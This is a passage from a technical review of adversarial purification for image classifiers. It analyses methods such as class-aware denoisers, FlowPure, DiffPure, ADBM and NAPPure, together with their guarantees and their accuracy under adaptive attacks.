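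### Why the closer image was the worse recovery

Gong and colleagues trained a pixel-only network and a class-aware one, whose training also penalised mismatched labels. The pixel-only network came closer to the original images, with an average pixel error of 9.32, but it restored only 42.80% of the labels, half as many as the class-aware network.

The 100-coordinate example shows how this can happen. The attack shifts every coordinate by 0.6, which moves the image a distance of 6 and the score by 60. Suppose one purifier removes 40% of the shift from each coordinate. Its output is 3.6 from the original, but the remaining shift still moves the score by 36, and the classifier is right about 27% of the time. Suppose a second purifier removes the whole shift but adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 to each coordinate. Its output is typically 6 from the original,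 as far away as the attacked image was, but the classifier is right 99.5% of the time.

Gong and colleagues' class-aware loss penalises the kind of error that the first purifier leaves. With x̂ = R(x') as the restored image and δ̂ = x' − x̂ as the estimated perturbation, it is

‖x̂ − x‖₁ + λ [CE(f(x̂), f(x)) + CE(f(x + δ̂), f(x'))].

The first term is the absolute pixel error. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier's predictions for two images are similar. One CE term compares the restored image with the clean one. The other measures whether adding the estimated perturbation to the clean image reproduces the classifier's wrong prediction. This second CE term discourages the network from restoring the label with a new perturbation.

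Varying λ shows the trade-off between pixels and labels:

| λ | Average pixel error | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.92 | 47.61% |
| 0.0125 | 12.79 | 81.00% |
| 0.025 | 13.04 | 85.71% |
| 0.05 | about 15 | 85.56% |

All four networks also trained on cropped and recombined images. With λ = 0, training on these images gave slightly better labels and slightly lower pixel error than the pixel-only network. The CE terms account for most of the gain in labels and all of the additional pixel error.

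The pixel-only network found much of the attack's pattern. When Gong and colleagues added its estimated perturbations to the clean images, the classifier repeated its original mistake 71.97% of the time. But the error left in the restored images still changed the label in 57.20% of cases. These shares total 129%, so for at least 29% of the test images, either the part the network removed or the part it left behind could fool the classifier alone.

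Denoised Smoothing, an earlier method, includes the CE term for the restored image but not the one for the perturbation. On ImageNet, it restored 86.64% of labels, slightly more than the class-aware network, but its average pixel error was 19.19. On CIFAR-10 images under PGD at 8/255, it restored 71.75% of labels with an error of 4.50, about 2.6 times the greatest distance the attack could have moved the image. Such a network is useful as a defence, but its output is little help in working out what the attacker did.

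Performance also depends on the classifier used in the CE terms. Gong and colleagues normally used VGG19, and an ordinary ResNet-50 gave similar results. With a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, the pixel error fell to 10.09, but the share of restored labels also fell, to 57.88%. They attribute the drop in restored labels to the robust classifier's lower accuracy. Another possible cause is that a robust classifier responds weakly to adversarial patterns, so the loss barely penalizes remnants that would still fool an ordinary classifier.

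Pixel-only training can work against some attacks. Under AutoAttack, which was absent from its training data, the pixel-only network restored 84.69% of labels, compared with 94.58% for the class-aware network. Under the attack that limits how far brightness moves between pixels, the pixel-only network restored 92.50%, even though its pixel error of 9.79 was higher than in the main test. How much harm a given pixel error does evidently depends on the attack.

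Gong and colleagues also tested a mix of images, one third attacked, one third with Gaussian noise and one third clean. Overall accuracy was 63.08% without a denoiser, 72.45% with the pixel-only network and 89.11% with the class-aware one. In the 100-coordinate example, recovery was impossible when attacked and clean images were mixed in equal numbers, because the two groups looked identical. The real attacks must have left enough of a trace for the network to treat the groups differently.

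### Separating the image from the perturbation

Attacks that try to change a classifier's label depend on its decision boundaries, so a purifier trained on them may learn patterns specific to that classifier. In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Naseer, Khan and colleagues made their training pairs without labels. They added random noise to an image, then took repeated gradient steps to push its features in a fixed VGG network as far as possible from those of the clean image. Their experiments suggested that perturbations with a large effect on features transfer better between classifiers.

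Naseer and colleagues train their purifier to restore the features. They also include a pixel loss, with a hundredth of the feature loss's weight, and a loss from a second network that learns to distinguish restored images from clean ones. Training did not reach a useful result without the feature loss. They left out the direct connection from input to output that many restoration networks have, because it could carry the perturbation to the output.

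Bai and colleagues made pairs in a similar way from 25,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16 brightness levels. Their network has two branches. The purification branch encodes x' as a list of features and decodes them into an estimate of the clean image. The reconstruction branch has its own encoder and is trained to rebuild x', including the perturbation, from both encoders' features. If the purification branch supplies the picture, the other encoder only needs to represent the perturbation. After training, the defender keeps only the purification branch.

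Bai and colleagues say that this design captures the perturbation distribution implicitly, but the losses don't force the branches to separate the picture from the perturbation. The reconstruction branch receives the whole attacked image, so it could copy both without using the purification branch's features. They replaced those features with random noise for one example image and took the change in the output as evidence of separation. They also found that the purifier worked less well when trained without the reconstruction branch. This second result shows that the reconstruction branch is useful, but neither test gives a probability for any perturbation.

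The method does not restore every image perfectly, although they claim that it "restores the perturbed images perfectly". In their own results, the classifier made errors on 2.4% of clean images, and it would make the same errors on perfectly restored ones. Under attacks computed on an ensemble, the error rate after restoration averaged 14.9%, so at least one image in eight was not restored perfectly. The rate was 5.5% under FGSM and 26.2% under TI-DIM.

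These figures come from fairly easy conditions. The attacker computed the perturbations on other classifiers, and the classifier under test had already been trained on attacked images, so it had some resistance without a purifier. Bai and colleagues also report reducing the attacks' success rate from 61.7% to 14.9%. But 61.7% is the average error of the weakest competing purifier in their results, so the comparison overstates the gain over better ones. Naseer and colleagues' purifier, for example, had an average error of 21.0% in the same test.

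The evidence is stronger for the claim that purification doesn't harm clean images. Accuracy on 1,000 clean images went from 97.6% to 97.7%, a difference of one image. A variant with added noise lowered another classifier's accuracy on 50,000 clean images from 82.41% to 81.40%. To show how well the pixels are recovered, Bai and colleagues rely on example images and maps of the remaining errors. Removing the pixel loss from training weakened the defence only slightly, whereas removing the feature loss weakened it badly. Like HGD, the method mostly learns to restore what a classifier responds to.

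### Following a path from attacked to clean

The purifier that Collaert and colleagues built, FlowPure, removes the perturbation in small steps. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity that carries samples from one distribution to another. In the version trained on attacks, the samples start as attacked images and end as clean ones. (Another version starts from Gaussian noise.)

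Each training example goes through three steps:

1. Attack a clean image x₁ to produce its partner x₀.
2. Choose a time t at random between 0 and 1, and mix the images: x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁.
3. Adjust the network v to reduce ‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

The path between the two images is a straight line, so the correct velocity, x₁ − x₀, is the same at every point. Since x₀ is the clean image plus δ, this velocity is −δ. The mixed image contains a fraction 1 − t of the perturbation, and the network learns to estimate all of δ from that fraction.

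To purify an image, FlowPure starts at t = 0 and takes ten steps, each of which adds a tenth of the predicted velocity:

x ← x + v(x, t)/10.

Collaert and colleagues trained one purifier on ten-step PGD, with budgets drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.05, or almost 13 brightness levels. They trained another on CW with random settings, including the constant c and the number of steps (up to 50). To save computation, they skipped the usual search over c and let the attack continue after it had succeeded. Both training sets include some nearly clean images, for which the correct velocity is close to zero, so each purifier learns to leave clean images mostly unchanged.

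The predicted velocity at t = 0 also helps detect attacks, because its length estimates the perturbation's size. This length separated PGD examples from clean images almost perfectly, but it separated CW examples less well because their perturbations are smaller. A defender can therefore find many of the attacked images without knowing how often attacks occur.

Training uses squared error, so the best velocity is again an average over the possible clean images. Shorter steps let the network revise its estimate, and the image can settle near one of them instead of a blurred average.

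Taking several steps can also do harm if the paths cross. In the 100-coordinate example, the attack lowered the score of the clean class +1 image from 34 to −26. One full step with a perfectly trained network would add 60 to the score and restore the image. But halfway along the path, the remaining shift is 0.3, the strength at which the two classes have identical distributions. The paths of the two classes run in opposite directions through the same region, so their average velocity there is zero. With ten steps, the score rises to about −2, then falls to about −16, so the classifier is still wrong. With infinitely many steps, the score would return to exactly −26.

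Real perturbations often leave recognisable traces, so the network can usually predict which direction to move the image. FlowPure's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that crossing paths are not a serious problem there. They could still be a problem for attacks that make images look like ordinary members of another class.

### Known attacks, unfamiliar attacks and a harder dataset

On CIFAR-10, each purifier was more than 92% accurate under the attack it had trained on. On clean images, the PGD-trained purifier scored 96.00% and the CW-trained one 95.96%, both slightly higher than the classifier alone.

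Collaert and colleagues tested the purifiers under favourable conditions. They computed the training and test perturbations against the same kind of classifier, so the classifier, attack and budget differed little between training and testing. Their results concern only labels, but they say that the PGD-trained purifier's outputs look cleaner than its competitors' and often lack small flaws present in the original photographs. Removing those flaws is still a recovery error, though a viewer may like the result.

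Results were much worse on CIFAR-100, even though the image size and PGD budget were the same. With the PGD-trained purifier, accuracy was 80.75% on clean images but only 52.90% under PGD. With the CW-trained purifier, accuracy under PGD was even lower.

Training a purifier on an attack therefore doesn't guarantee that it will restore the correct label. The PGD-trained purifier even did better under CW than under PGD. A CW perturbation is only just large enough to change the label, so removing part of it may be enough to restore the correct one, whereas PGD uses its whole budget and leaves the purifier less room for error. CIFAR-100 also has more wrong classes close to each image, so a leftover perturbation that would be harmless on CIFAR-10 may change the label. Without pixel errors for the two datasets, we can't tell whether FlowPure removed less of the perturbation on CIFAR-100 or the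 classifier was more sensitive to what remained.

Training on the same attack used in the test didn't guarantee the best result. DiffPure, which never trains on attacks, averaged 60.03% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100, though its accuracy on clean images was only 61.65%.

Collaert and colleagues also tested attacks from the AutoAttack suite that were not used in training. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and its targeted form pushes the classifier toward a particular wrong class. FAB searches for a small change that crosses a decision boundary. Square is the random-search attack mentioned earlier. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

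| Attack | Norm | Trained on PGD | Trained on CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | ℓ∞ | 92.1% | 89.2% |
| Targeted APGD | ℓ∞ | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| FAB | ℓ∞ | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Square | ℓ∞ | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| APGD | ℓ2 | 16.4% | 51.8% |
| Targeted APGD | ℓ2 | 10.0% | 46.7% |
| FAB | ℓ2 | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Square | ℓ2 | 81.0% | 85.3% |

The PGD-trained purifier transferred almost perfectly to ℓ∞ APGD, with 92.1% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 16.4% on ℓ2 APGD. An ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels, which were absent from the purifier's training data. Training on the same norm helps, but it isn't enough if the attack uses that norm differently. The CW-trained purifier was trained on ℓ2 perturbations and still failed on nearly half of the ℓ2 APGD examples.

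The CW-trained purifier did better on seven of the eight attacks. Collaert and colleagues suggested that what a purifier learns from PGD applies more widely. That fits the comparison between PGD and CW, especially on CIFAR-100, but the results across all eight attacks give little support for it as a general rule.

### Breaking up the pattern first

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FMVP* that training a network to map attacked videos directly to clean ones encourages "lazy learning". The two versions are so similar that the network can reach a low pixel error while leaving the perturbation's structure in place. They also expect the perturbation to be harder to remove from video because its pattern can continue from frame to frame.

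To solve this, they damage the pattern before purifying the video. They keep a random 20% to 60% of the values in each attacked training clip and replace the rest with Gaussian noise. They then train a flow-matching network to turn the damaged clip into the clean one, so it has to fill in the missing values from their surroundings. Purification uses the same kind of masking. It worked better with ten or twelve steps than with fifteen or twenty.

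Tang and colleagues tested the method on 500 correctly classified clips from each of two collections of short videos of human actions. They measured robustness as the share of successfully attacked clips whose correct label the purifier restored. Ordinary flow matching restored 79.0% under PGD, and masking raised this to 84.0%. Accuracy on clean clips fell from 94.5% to 93.0%.

They also added a loss that compares the predicted and correct velocities at each frequency. It weights low frequencies most, so it penalises high-frequency errors less, although they say it suppresses high-frequency remnants of the attack. On its own, the loss raised accuracy under PGD by only one percentage point.

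Tang and colleagues report that their full method restored 87.5% under PGD and 89.5% under CW, using a separate purifier trained on each attack. The PGD-trained purifier restored 81.0% under CW, and the CW-trained one restored 78.5% under PGD. Even with masking, then, each purifier did worse on the attack it wasn't trained on.

The gain from masking is evidence that direct mapping leaves harmful patterns behind, but this may not be because training lets the network leave in perturbation it could remove. In unmasked flow matching, a network that leaves the entire perturbation in place has an average loss of ‖δ‖², and removing half of it would cut that loss by 75%. Training therefore penalizes the network for leaving in any part it can identify. Remnants could survive because several perturbations fit the same input and the network averages them. Masking may help partly because the noise covers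 the perturbation, as in DiffPure.

Restoring the label again did not mean recovering the original pixels. After purification by the PGD-trained network, the clips were on average further from the originals than the attacked clips had been. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most eight brightness levels, which keeps the peak signal-to-noise ratio at about 30.1 decibels or higher. The purified clips averaged 29.6 decibels on one collection and 29.5 on the other, a typical error of more than eight levels.

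## Can added noise and a model of clean images do the work instead?

A defender who cannot learn p(δ | x) can try to mask the perturbation with noise from a known distribution. DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind, uses a diffusion model trained only on clean images and needs no information about the classifier.

### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start by adding Gaussian noise to the attacked image:

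x_t = √ᾱ_t · x' + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z.

Here z is a list of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one, and t counts the noising steps. The coefficient ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the image fades while the noise gets stronger. The defender chooses the step τ at which to stop adding noise. In their main CIFAR-10 test, Nie and colleagues stopped a tenth of the way through the schedule, which is step 100 of the usual 1,000.

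A diffusion network z_θ then removes the noise. It learned to do this by predicting the noise added to clean images, with the loss ‖z − z_θ(x_t, t)‖². DiffPure runs the network from step τ back to step 0. At each step it subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales the image and adds a little fresh noise. The fresh noise makes the output one plausible image instead of an average of many.

### Why the method works for noise

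Suppose for a moment that x' is a clean image plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and let p(x') be the density of such noisy images. Tweedie's formula, a standard result in statistics, gives the average of the possible clean images:

E[x | x'] = x' + σ²∇log p(x').

The proof starts from the density of noisy images, p(x'), which is the prior times the Gaussian density of x' around x, integrated over all clean images x. Differentiating that Gaussian density with respect to x' multiplies it by (x − x')/σ². Dividing the gradient of p(x') by p(x') then gives ∇log p(x') as the posterior average of (x − x')/σ². Rearranging gives the formula.

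The defender needs only the gradient of log p(x'), called the score, and doesn't have to write down the prior or search over clean images. A diffusion network provides the score by predicting the noise z, because the best prediction of z is −σ∇log p(x').

For other kinds of perturbation, the same steps show that ∇log p(x') is the posterior average of ∇_δ log p(δ | x), if p(δ | x) is smooth. This gradient equals −δ/σ² only for Gaussian noise, in which case the score gives the average perturbation directly. Otherwise, the defender would need to know p(δ | x) to interpret the score. An FGSM perturbation has no such gradient, because all its probability lies on a single point.

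In the 100-coordinate example, the attack moved an image of class +1 from a score of 34 to −26. A defender could still apply the formula by treating the attack's shift of 0.6 per coordinate as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.6. With the true density of attacked images, this gives an estimate with a score of about −27.4, which is slightly further from the original than the attacked image was.

DiffPure adds its own Gaussian noise so that the formula applies. But the formula then describes the image before this noise was added, which is the attacked image x', not the clean image x. If the diffusion model had been trained on attacked images, a perfect denoiser would estimate the whole attacked image, including the perturbation. DiffPure relies on a model trained only on clean images, so that its output resembles them.

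### What the theorems promise

Nie and colleagues justify this with a theorem about two distributions. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after t steps of noise, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p_t ‖ q_t) is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The theorem states that

∂D(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0,

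with equality only if p_t = q_t. More noise always brings the clean and attacked distributions closer together.

The theorem doesn't give the speed at which this happens, and it compares whole collections of images, not each attacked image with its original. In the 100-coordinate example, the attack swaps the two classes, so the collections of clean and attacked images are identical. Their divergence is zero even without added noise, yet the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time.

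Another theorem concerns the distance between the purified image x̂ and the original:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · C_s.

γ grows with the amount of noise, and C_s is an upper bound on the size of the network's output. C depends mainly on the number of pixel values, but also on the probability with which the inequality holds, which the user can choose. Nie and colleagues use the inequality to show why too much noise is harmful, since the last two terms grow with γ.

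But the bound includes the length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, however much noise the defender adds. The bound is smallest with no noise, when the purifier returns x' unchanged, so the theorem never guarantees an output closer to the original than the attacked image was. On CIFAR-10 at step 100, the middle term alone is more than seven times the length of the largest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. The purifier may still remove the perturbation, because the true error can be far below an upper bound.

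The experiments show the same trade-off. In Nie and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as they added noise, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best stopping point varied with the attack, from 7.5% to 15% of the schedule. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) later tested DiffPure against a stronger adaptive attack. When they raised the number of noising steps from 100 to 150, accuracy under attack rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, but clean accuracy dropped from 92.38% to 87.89%.

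*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tries to ease the trade-off by guiding the denoising so that its randomness does not change the image's content. One way to do this is to keep the output close to the input, but the input contains δ, so this can also restore part of the perturbation.

### How well the noise hides a perturbation

For CIFAR-10, the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, because diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. In the standard linear schedule, the noise variance added per step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, ᾱ is about 0.897, so the image and its perturbation have shrunk to 0.947 of their original contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.321.

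If the attack moved every pixel value by the full budget, the shift in each one is now

0.947 × 0.063 / 0.321 ≈ 0.19 noise standard deviations.

Over the whole image, the length of the shift is √3072 times as large, or about 10.3 noise standard deviations.

An observer who has both the clean and the attacked image could try to tell which of them DiffPure has noised. From a single pixel value, the observer would be right about 54% of the time. By combining all the pixel values, each weighted by its entry in the perturbation δ, the observer would be wrong only about once in seven million trials. The noise therefore doesn't erase the perturbation, although it hides it from a denoiser that doesn't know the perturbation's direction.

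A classifier can still be sensitive to that direction. In the weighted-sum classifier, the perturbation moves the score about eight times as far as DiffPure's noise typically does, even though the noise is more than five times as long. An average CW perturbation, with a length of 0.42 on the usual scale, is easier to hide because it amounts to about 2.5 noise standard deviations over the whole image after the same 100 steps.

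Reducing the largest ℓ∞ perturbation to one standard deviation over the whole image would take about 500 steps. By then, very little of the picture would remain, because the standard deviation of the noise would be 1.7 times the faded picture's full range from black to white.

DiffPure can nevertheless remove much of a perturbation that its noise has only hidden. In a simplified model, the strength of a pattern across photographs follows a Gaussian distribution with variance v. The best denoiser for noise of variance s² keeps a fraction v/(v + s²) of the noisy image's component along that pattern, including any perturbation. At step 100, s is equivalent to about 43 brightness levels, so the denoiser keeps 5% along a fine pattern where photographs vary by only 10 levels and 84% along a coarse pattern where they vary by 100.

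Because this denoiser treats image detail and the perturbation alike, it removes most fine perturbations along with equally fine detail in the photograph, and leaves coarse perturbations largely in place. Real denoisers also adapt to edges and shapes, so the fractions are only a rough guide. But Maiya and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, where this kind of denoiser is least effective.

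On CIFAR-10, DiffPure works well against attackers who are unaware of it. Li and colleagues computed perturbations on an undefended classifier and passed the attacked images through DiffPure. Accuracy was 90.16%, compared with 92.51% on clean images, so the perturbations lowered the system's accuracy by only about two percentage points, although DiffPure had no model of δ.

### Is it the noise or the randomness?

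Adaptive attackers do much more damage, but DiffPure still resists them to some extent. Nie and colleagues compared their method with a version that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Under their adaptive attack, robust accuracy was 70.64% for the original and 39.86% for the version without fresh noise. This suggested that narrowing the gap between the distributions does not fully explain DiffPure's robustness, although later tests with stronger attacks found a much smaller difference between the two versions.

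In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by telling the attacker which random numbers the purifier would draw. They used two ways of running a diffusion model backwards. DDPM adds fresh noise during denoising, as DiffPure does, while DDIM's only randomness is the noise added at the start. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 against adaptive PGD with a budget of 8/255.

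| Random numbers the attacker knows | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27% | 42.19% |
| Those used to add noise | 45.41% | 4.98% |
| Those used in denoising | 38.00% | 42.19% |
| All of them | 16.80% | 4.98% |

Liu and colleagues argue that if the added noise removed the perturbation, both versions should still resist an attacker who knows that noise, since the purifier still adds it. But DDIM loses almost all its resistance in that case. They conclude that these purifiers mainly use randomness to keep attackers from finding the most effective attack direction, and have little ability to remove perturbations.

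The experiment is strong evidence that the denoiser cannot remove a perturbation designed for one particular draw of noise, but weaker evidence against the theorem. The noise brings the two distributions closer only because it is unpredictable. Once the attacker knows the draw, the noise is a fixed pattern added to both images and no longer hides the difference between them. The narrowing of the gap therefore depends on the randomness, so the two explanations partly overlap.

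The conclusion also doesn't apply to an unaware attacker, who computes δ without considering the purifier. The purifier plays no part in that attacker's search for a direction, so DiffPure's 90.16% against such an attacker cannot come from confusing the search.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise finds that closer distributions do not explain why some diffusion models improve robustness more than others. It divides resistance to adaptive attacks into two parts. One remains when the random numbers are fixed and depends mainly on how strongly the purifier compresses the space of images. The other arises because randomness worsens the attacker's gradients.

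### Putting the perturbation back into training

Training the denoiser on perturbations should help if it is poor at removing them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on images that contained both Gaussian noise and a perturbation. Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, so the researchers first gave the perturbation's values a Gaussian distribution. They ranked the values and replaced each with the number of the same rank in a set of Gaussian random numbers. This preserves much of the arrangement that makes a perturbation effective.

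When the attacker knew all the random numbers, the training raised DDPM's accuracy from 16.80% to 39.16% and DDIM's from 4.98% to 17.09%. The gains were smaller when the attacker did not know them, from 47.27% to 51.46% for DDPM and from 42.19% to 46.48% for DDIM. The large improvement with known random numbers suggests that the networks learned to remove more of the perturbation.

The results depended on the training perturbations. For DDPM, training on perturbations that made the classifier err gave the 51.46%, while training on perturbations that only increased the pixel error gave 46.97%, slightly worse than no extra training. Gong and colleagues had similarly found that a network needs some information from the classifier to restore labels well.

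Li and colleagues' adversarial diffusion bridge model, ADBM, changes the diffusion model's starting point. DiffPure feeds a noised attacked image to a network that expects a noised clean one. ADBM trains the network to go directly from the noised attacked image to the clean image. Its training inputs can be written as

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (z + b_t δ),

and its loss is the average of

‖z + b_t δ − z_θ(x_t, t)‖².

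With δ = 0, this is the ordinary diffusion loss. Otherwise the network has to predict the perturbation together with the noise, so that subtracting its prediction removes both. The weight of the perturbation is

b_t = ᾱ_τ√(1 − ᾱ_t) / ((1 − ᾱ_τ)√ᾱ_t).

At the stopping step τ, the input is exactly the noised attacked image. For τ = 100, b_τδ is the shift of 0.19 noise standard deviations per pixel value calculated above. The weight b_t falls to zero as t does. Li and colleagues derived b_t by requiring δ to cancel out of the formula for each denoising step, because the defender doesn't know δ when purifying an image. After training, ADBM therefore runs the same way as DiffPure, with different network parameters.

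### The guarantee at zero loss

Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for ADBM when it denoises in a single DDIM step:

E‖x̂ − x‖² ≤ τ · (1 − ᾱ_τ)/ᾱ_τ · loss.

When the purifier denoises in one step, the error in the purified image is the network's prediction error at step τ multiplied by √((1 − ᾱ_τ)/ᾱ_τ). The extra factor τ appears because the loss is averaged over all the noising steps, and in the worst case the whole error comes from the last step. If the loss is zero, the purifier recovers the clean image exactly. DiffPure's bound can't guarantee exact recovery because it always contains ‖δ‖.

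The loss cannot reach zero, however. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so many different clean images could have produced the same noised input. Even the best network can only predict an average of these images, and their spread around it remains in the loss.

The condition is strict even if the loss doesn't have to reach zero. For τ = 100, the bound on the squared pixel error is about 11.5 times the loss. The network would have to predict z + b_tδ with a typical error below 2% of the noise's standard deviation to guarantee that the purified image is closer to the original than an image attacked with the full budget of 8/255. Much of this strictness comes from the factor τ, so ADBM may do better than the bound suggests. The guarantee also assumes that the loss on the image being purified is as low as in training, which may not hold for a new attack.

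Li and colleagues also argue that, with infinitely many denoising steps, ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to produce an image that is not adversarial. They assume that the learned denoising process exactly reverses the noising process.

### What ADBM gains in practice

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The tests used PGD with 200 steps. Because the purifier's output varies randomly between runs, the attacker averaged the gradient over 20 runs at each step. ADBM trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, so the attacks under the other norms were new to it. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

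| Attack | DiffPure | ADBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| Adaptive, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Adaptive, ℓ1 budget of 12 | 44.3% | 49.6% |
| Adaptive, ℓ2 budget of 1 | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Unaware, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 90.2% | 90.4% |

The improvements against adaptive attackers are modest but appear under all three norms. Li and colleagues repeated each of these attacks three times on 512 images, and the results typically varied by about two percentage points. ADBM's accuracy under the adaptive ℓ∞ attack was 45.7% with only one denoising step, which is the setting the guarantee covers.

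ADBM hardly improves on DiffPure against the unaware attacker, because DiffPure's accuracy there was already close to its accuracy on clean images. A purifier that uses information about δ could still do better by preserving more of the image. The attack-trained version of FlowPure did so on CIFAR-10, where it was more accurate than DiffPure on both clean images and PGD examples. ADBM still adds noise as DiffPure does, so it loses about as much detail.

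Most of ADBM's gain depends on how it generates its training perturbations. The full method passes a noised image through one denoising step and then the classifier, and runs three steps of PGD to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the noise z and the noising step t fixed. Li and colleagues removed each part of this procedure in turn.

| Training | Accuracy under adaptive ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|
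| No perturbations (DiffPure) | 42.2% |
| Perturbations raise ADBM's own loss, not the classifier's | 44.0% |
| The noise z varies during the attack | 43.7% |
| The noising step t varies during the attack | 44.3% |
| Full method | 47.7% |

Each change removes more than half of the improvement. If the noise or the noising step keeps changing, three PGD steps are probably too few to find a strong perturbation, so the network trains on weak ones. Knowing that an attack's budget is 8/255 evidently helps much less than having good examples of its perturbations.

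Some of what ADBM learns applies to other classifiers. When Li and colleagues placed a purifier trained with one classifier in front of a vision transformer, average accuracy over the three adaptive attacks was 43.2%. It was 45.1% with a purifier trained with the transformer itself and 39.5% with DiffPure.

### Estimating the image and the perturbation together

*NAPPure* adds knowledge about the perturbation without training a purifier on attacks. It is meant mainly for changes other than adding δ, such as blurring an image, covering part of it or distorting its shape. The defender knows the type of change, written as a function g, but not its parameters φ. For a blur, φ is the small grid of weights used to mix neighbouring pixels. The method looks for the image and parameters that maximise

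log p(x) + log p(φ) + log p(x' | x, φ).

A diffusion model approximates the first term. The second penalises strong changes, and the third requires g(x, φ) to be close to x'. The search starts with x equal to x' and φ set to no change, then adjusts x and φ alternately for 500 steps.

The last term helps only if g restricts what the change can look like. When g adds an arbitrary δ and all values of δ are equally likely, the defender can choose any image x and set δ = x' − x to account for the difference. The last two terms then have no effect on the choice, and the method reduces to finding the most probable clean image. *NAPPure* derives this result and equates it with the objective of an earlier purifier.

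For ordinary additive attacks, the method therefore adds only a penalty on the squared length of δ, which would not help in the 100-coordinate example.

Restricting the type of change helps much more. The table shows accuracy on traffic signs when the attacker targets each complete system. In the last column, the method must allow for all four types of change at once.

| Change to the image | DiffPure | NAPPure, type known | NAPPure, type unknown |
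|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.52% | 86.91% | 76.17% |
| Covered patch | 46.29% | 74.22% | 57.23% |
| Distortion | 21.88% | 51.37% | 37.37% |
| Added perturbation | 60.74% | 83.20% | 66.40% |

Knowing the attack type raises accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points here. Accuracy also depends on the weights given to the method's terms, and for distortion it ranged from 4% to 57% as those weights varied. The weights came from a search on attacked validation images, so even the version that isn't given the attack type uses some information about the attacks.

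The accuracies in this table are not comparable with those for ADBM, because the attacks differ in strength. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 79.10% in *NAPPure*'s test of additive attacks and 42.2% in Li and colleagues' test with the same budget.

### Other assumptions about the perturbation

Many purifiers, including DiffPure, don't use attacked images and assume only that enough Gaussian noise will cover δ. Collaert and colleagues built a version of FlowPure for defenders who don't know the attack. It makes the same assumption, because it learns to remove Gaussian noise instead of PGD or CW perturbations.

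Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, rely on this assumption even more heavily. They add more noise than earlier purifiers, both before and during denoising, and use a correction that keeps the result close to the original sample. They report a record accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. But AutoAttack can be a weak test for randomised purifiers. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured 62.70% accuracy for DiffPure under AutoAttack, about 20 points higher than under their PGD attack.

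Other purifiers from 2026, including those by Tang et al. and by Wesego and Rooshenas, can also learn from examples of attacks. This approach relies on future perturbations resembling the ones in training.

Another approach is to choose the amount of noise for each image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this using the length of the score, ‖∇log p_t(x)‖, averaged over several low noise levels. This average tends to be larger for images that are improbable under the diffusion model, and in the paper's measurements on CIFAR-10 it also rose with the attack's budget. The method compares each image's value with the average for 5,000 clean images and adds more noise when it is high.

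This raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.71% to 93.29%. Accuracy under adaptive PGD went from 47.98% to 48.63%, a change about as large as the variation between runs, so the benefit came mainly from altering clean images less.

The method assumes that a harmful perturbation makes an image look less natural. This was true of the PGD examples Sun and colleagues measured, but it may not be true of attacks like AdvFlow, which use a model of clean images to avoid detection.

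## What happens when the attacker knows the recovery method?

Publishing a purifier changes the distribution it has to reverse, because an adaptive attacker computes perturbations against the purifier and classifier together. The defender can retrain on the new perturbations, but the attacker can then target the retrained purifier. ADBM shortens this cycle by recomputing its training perturbations as the purifier learns, but an attacker can still compute new perturbations against the finished purifier.

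### Purifiers trained on attacks

Gong and colleagues ran PGD against their denoisers and the classifier together, on ImageNet with a budget of 20/255. The table compares the results with those from their main test, in which the attacker did not know about the denoiser.

| Network | Labels restored, unaware | Labels restored, adaptive | Pixel error, unaware | Pixel error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
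| Pixel-only | 42.80% | 33.20% | 9.32 | 9.76 |
| Denoised Smoothing | 86.64% | 27.27% | 19.19 | 16.21 |
| Class-aware | 85.71% | 36.29% | 13.04 | 12.24 |

The class-aware network restored fewer than half as many labels under the adaptive attack as in the main test, yet its output was slightly closer to the original images. The comparison is loose because the main test mixes several attacks. Still, the adaptive attack evidently worked by leaving an error that affects the classifier more strongly, and it didn't need a larger error to do so.

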